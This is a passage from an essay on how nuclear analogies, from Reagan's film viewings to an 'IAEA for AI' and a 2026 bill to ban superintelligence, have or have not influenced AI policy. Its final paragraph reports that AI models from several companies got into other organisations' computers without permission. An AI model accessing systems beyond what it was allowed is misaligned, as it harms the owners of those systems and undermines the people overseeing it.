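A film could change policy without changing public opinion if it influenced a policymaker. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about six weeks before it aired. Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, caused a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union.

In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote on 10 October that the film was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". But he drew the lesson that America had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. He still placed new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

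Craig may still be partly right, since Reagan did become more conciliatory in 1984 and later signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But in autumn 1983 the Soviet air force also shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet commanders nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a real attack. The film or either of these events could have frightened Reagan, and his diary shows only that the film depressed him.

*WarGames* is a clearer case from the same year. In June 1983 Reagan watched the film, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his top general whether it could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than that. The review that followed led to a presidential directive on computer security in 1984. The film had led Reagan to ask a question that officials could investigate, and their answer justified the policy.

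The nearest equivalent for AI involved a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, not Oppenheimer. President Biden watched it in 2023, some months before he signed an order on AI safety. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, suggested to the Associated Press that Biden was already concerned about AI and that the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

### Whether leaders reason from analogies

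Historians were debating whether analogies shape leaders' decisions long before anyone applied the question to AI. Some think leaders work out what to do by comparing the present with the past, while others think they decide first and look for a suitable comparison afterwards. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tried to settle the matter in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how the United States chose to fight in Vietnam in 1965.

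Khong argues that an analogy helps decision-makers to do six things: define the situation, see what is at stake, find a possible response, and judge that response's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. The Manhattan Project analogy does all six, which helps to explain its appeal to advocates of a national AI programme. On their view, America is in a race for survival and so needs a crash programme. They can argue that such a programme has worked before, that it is justified because the enemy would build the weapon anyway, and that the great danger is coming second.

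Khong's evidence that leaders meant what they said came partly from private records. President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with the Korean War in confidential papers and meetings as well as in speeches, which suggests that they weren't doing it just for show. The comparison also helps to explain why they chose to escalate gradually. They remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced too far. Other theories don't explain the choice of gradual escalation, because many policies would have served the general aim of containing communism.

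*Analogies and Metaphors and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a review of later research, agrees with Khong and concludes that analogies are much more than "cheap talk". But leaders also have good reason to use analogies they don't believe, because analogies can win public support. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2025) reports experiments in which historical analogies increased Americans' confidence in their leaders' foreign policy decisions. Private records are therefore better evidence than speeches of whether an analogy influenced a decision.

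Very little evidence about AI would pass Khong's test. Altman's 2015 email to Musk comes closest, because it was private and he wrote it before they founded OpenAI. But Altman had already decided that somebody other than Google should develop AI first, and the email does not show whether he took the plan from the Manhattan Project or only the name. The 2024 commission's recommendation and the Genesis Mission are public documents. The Genesis Mission also fails the second part of the test, because it called for 26 scientific challenges without a budget, which a president reasoning from the Manhattan Project would have been unlikely to choose.

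Historians may know more in thirty years, when archives open. For now, one can only look at what policies borrow.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The three proposed an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and limit how companies released them. It would cover only projects above a certain level of capability or computing power and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

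This is a real borrowing, and the authors named their model. But it has had no comparable result, as no such agency exists more than three years later.

Hatz reports several objections that scholars have made to an "IAEA for AI".

- The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. It can report a violation, but it has to leave any punishment to governments and the United Nations. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.
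- Inspectors can count and weigh uranium. Software is spread across many places and changes constantly.
- AI may develop faster than an international body can write rules for it.
- Companies do most of the important work, whereas the IAEA deals mainly with states.
- Governments do not agree about how dangerous AI is.

The point about software is the most serious, though OpenAI's proposal already partly addressed it by using computing power as one of its thresholds. Hatz describes research on past arms control which concludes that the problem could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and developed their methods in advance. The disagreement between governments may be harder to overcome. One of the works she reviews argues that the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and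 both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding about AI.

### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review by the problem they try to solve.

| Problem | History they use | One lesson they draw |
|---|---|---|
| How to handle a powerful technology in its early years | The discovery of fission, the Manhattan Project and the first plans for control | A crisis can briefly make radical plans respectable |
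| How rival countries can avoid disaster | Deterrence and the arms race | Safety research can backfire if it encourages countries to use a system sooner |
| Which treaties and agencies to set up | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Permitted and banned systems should be easy to tell apart |
| How to regulate companies at home | Nuclear power stations | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

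Writers in the last group focus on how governments license reactors, investigate accidents and decide who pays for the damage, not on bombs. They also look at aviation and medicines. Hatz finds this the most optimistic part of the literature, probably because the rules in these fields have worked reasonably well and do not depend on rival powers trusting each other.

Hatz defends the comparison against critics, who often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for it to be useful, by identifying three uses that do not require the two to be closely alike. The comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people say exactly how the situations differ. It provides warnings about what not to do. It also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, since nobody can call international control unthinkable when the United States formally proposed it in 1946.

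Her point about warnings is persuasive, because a researcher who works out why nuclear inspections would fail for AI learns from the difference between the two technologies. It also fits Paul Bartha's conditions for a good analogy, since an argument that a method will not carry over from one case to another doesn't depend on the cases being alike.

The claim about bold ideas, by contrast, is about influence. The historical plans have evidently encouraged scholars, some of whom now propose a treaty for AI that would allow a limited number of countries to have the most advanced systems and share the benefits with the rest. It is less clear whether the plans have encouraged any government. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations, so her review cannot show how many people studied it and found it unhelpful.

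She notes that the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, draws on product safety rules. Designs modelled on nuclear governance have been much more common in proposals than in legislation.

### The sentence of May 2023

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three AI companies signed it.

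The signatories compared AI with nuclear war only in how much attention it deserved. They did not claim that AI works like a bomb, that anyone was in a race or that a government should run the laboratories. Supporters of a crash programme and supporters of a ban could both have signed the statement.

The press covered the statement heavily. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quickly responded that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and about a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. Roussel and colleagues note that 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks at the summit, and that a group of governments later agreed to link their new AI safety institutes.

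That is the best evidence that a nuclear comparison affected policy, but the order of events does not prove it. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the week before the statement came out. An open letter in March had already called for a six-month pause, and ChatGPT had been alarming people since the winter. He might have held the summit anyway. If the statement did make a difference, that may have been because of who signed it, since a sentence about nuclear war from somebody unknown would not have reached Downing Street.

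The public seems to have lost interest quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Search figures are a crude measure, since people can worry about something without searching for it, but they fit the finding that messages about children do better than messages about the end of the world.

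### Twenty years in prison

The most literal borrowing of 2026 is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on 23 September. (MeriTalk gives the date as 3 September, probably a typo.) The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that anyone built. The government would dissolve any company that broke the law, a punishment the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

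*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call such systems AGI, so the ban would apply much earlier than the bill's title suggests.

Sanders also used nuclear history to answer the objection that China would carry on. He told the Associated Press that Reagan, an arch-conservative, had been smart enough to sit down with Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty, and that America could do the same now. Reagan is a shrewd example for a left-wing senator who needs Republican votes, though the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

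The sponsors set the maximum prison sentence for individuals at 20 years, which they call "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Federal law does set a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power with a nuclear weapons programme, and for many crimes involving nuclear material. But the comparison is badly wrong for the main offence, which is taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authorisation. Since 2004 the penalty for that under the Atomic Energy Act has been at least 25 years in prison, and it can be life.

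The maximum sentence for building a superintelligence would therefore be five years shorter than the minimum for building an atomic bomb. If Sanders and Casar had based the sentence on the danger and the nuclear precedent, they would probably have made it harsher, since their bill covers systems able to disempower humanity. They more likely chose a severe but familiar number and then looked for a comparison to defend it. Their stated reasons for the bill also suggest this. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office justified it mainly by citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into other organisations' computers without permission.
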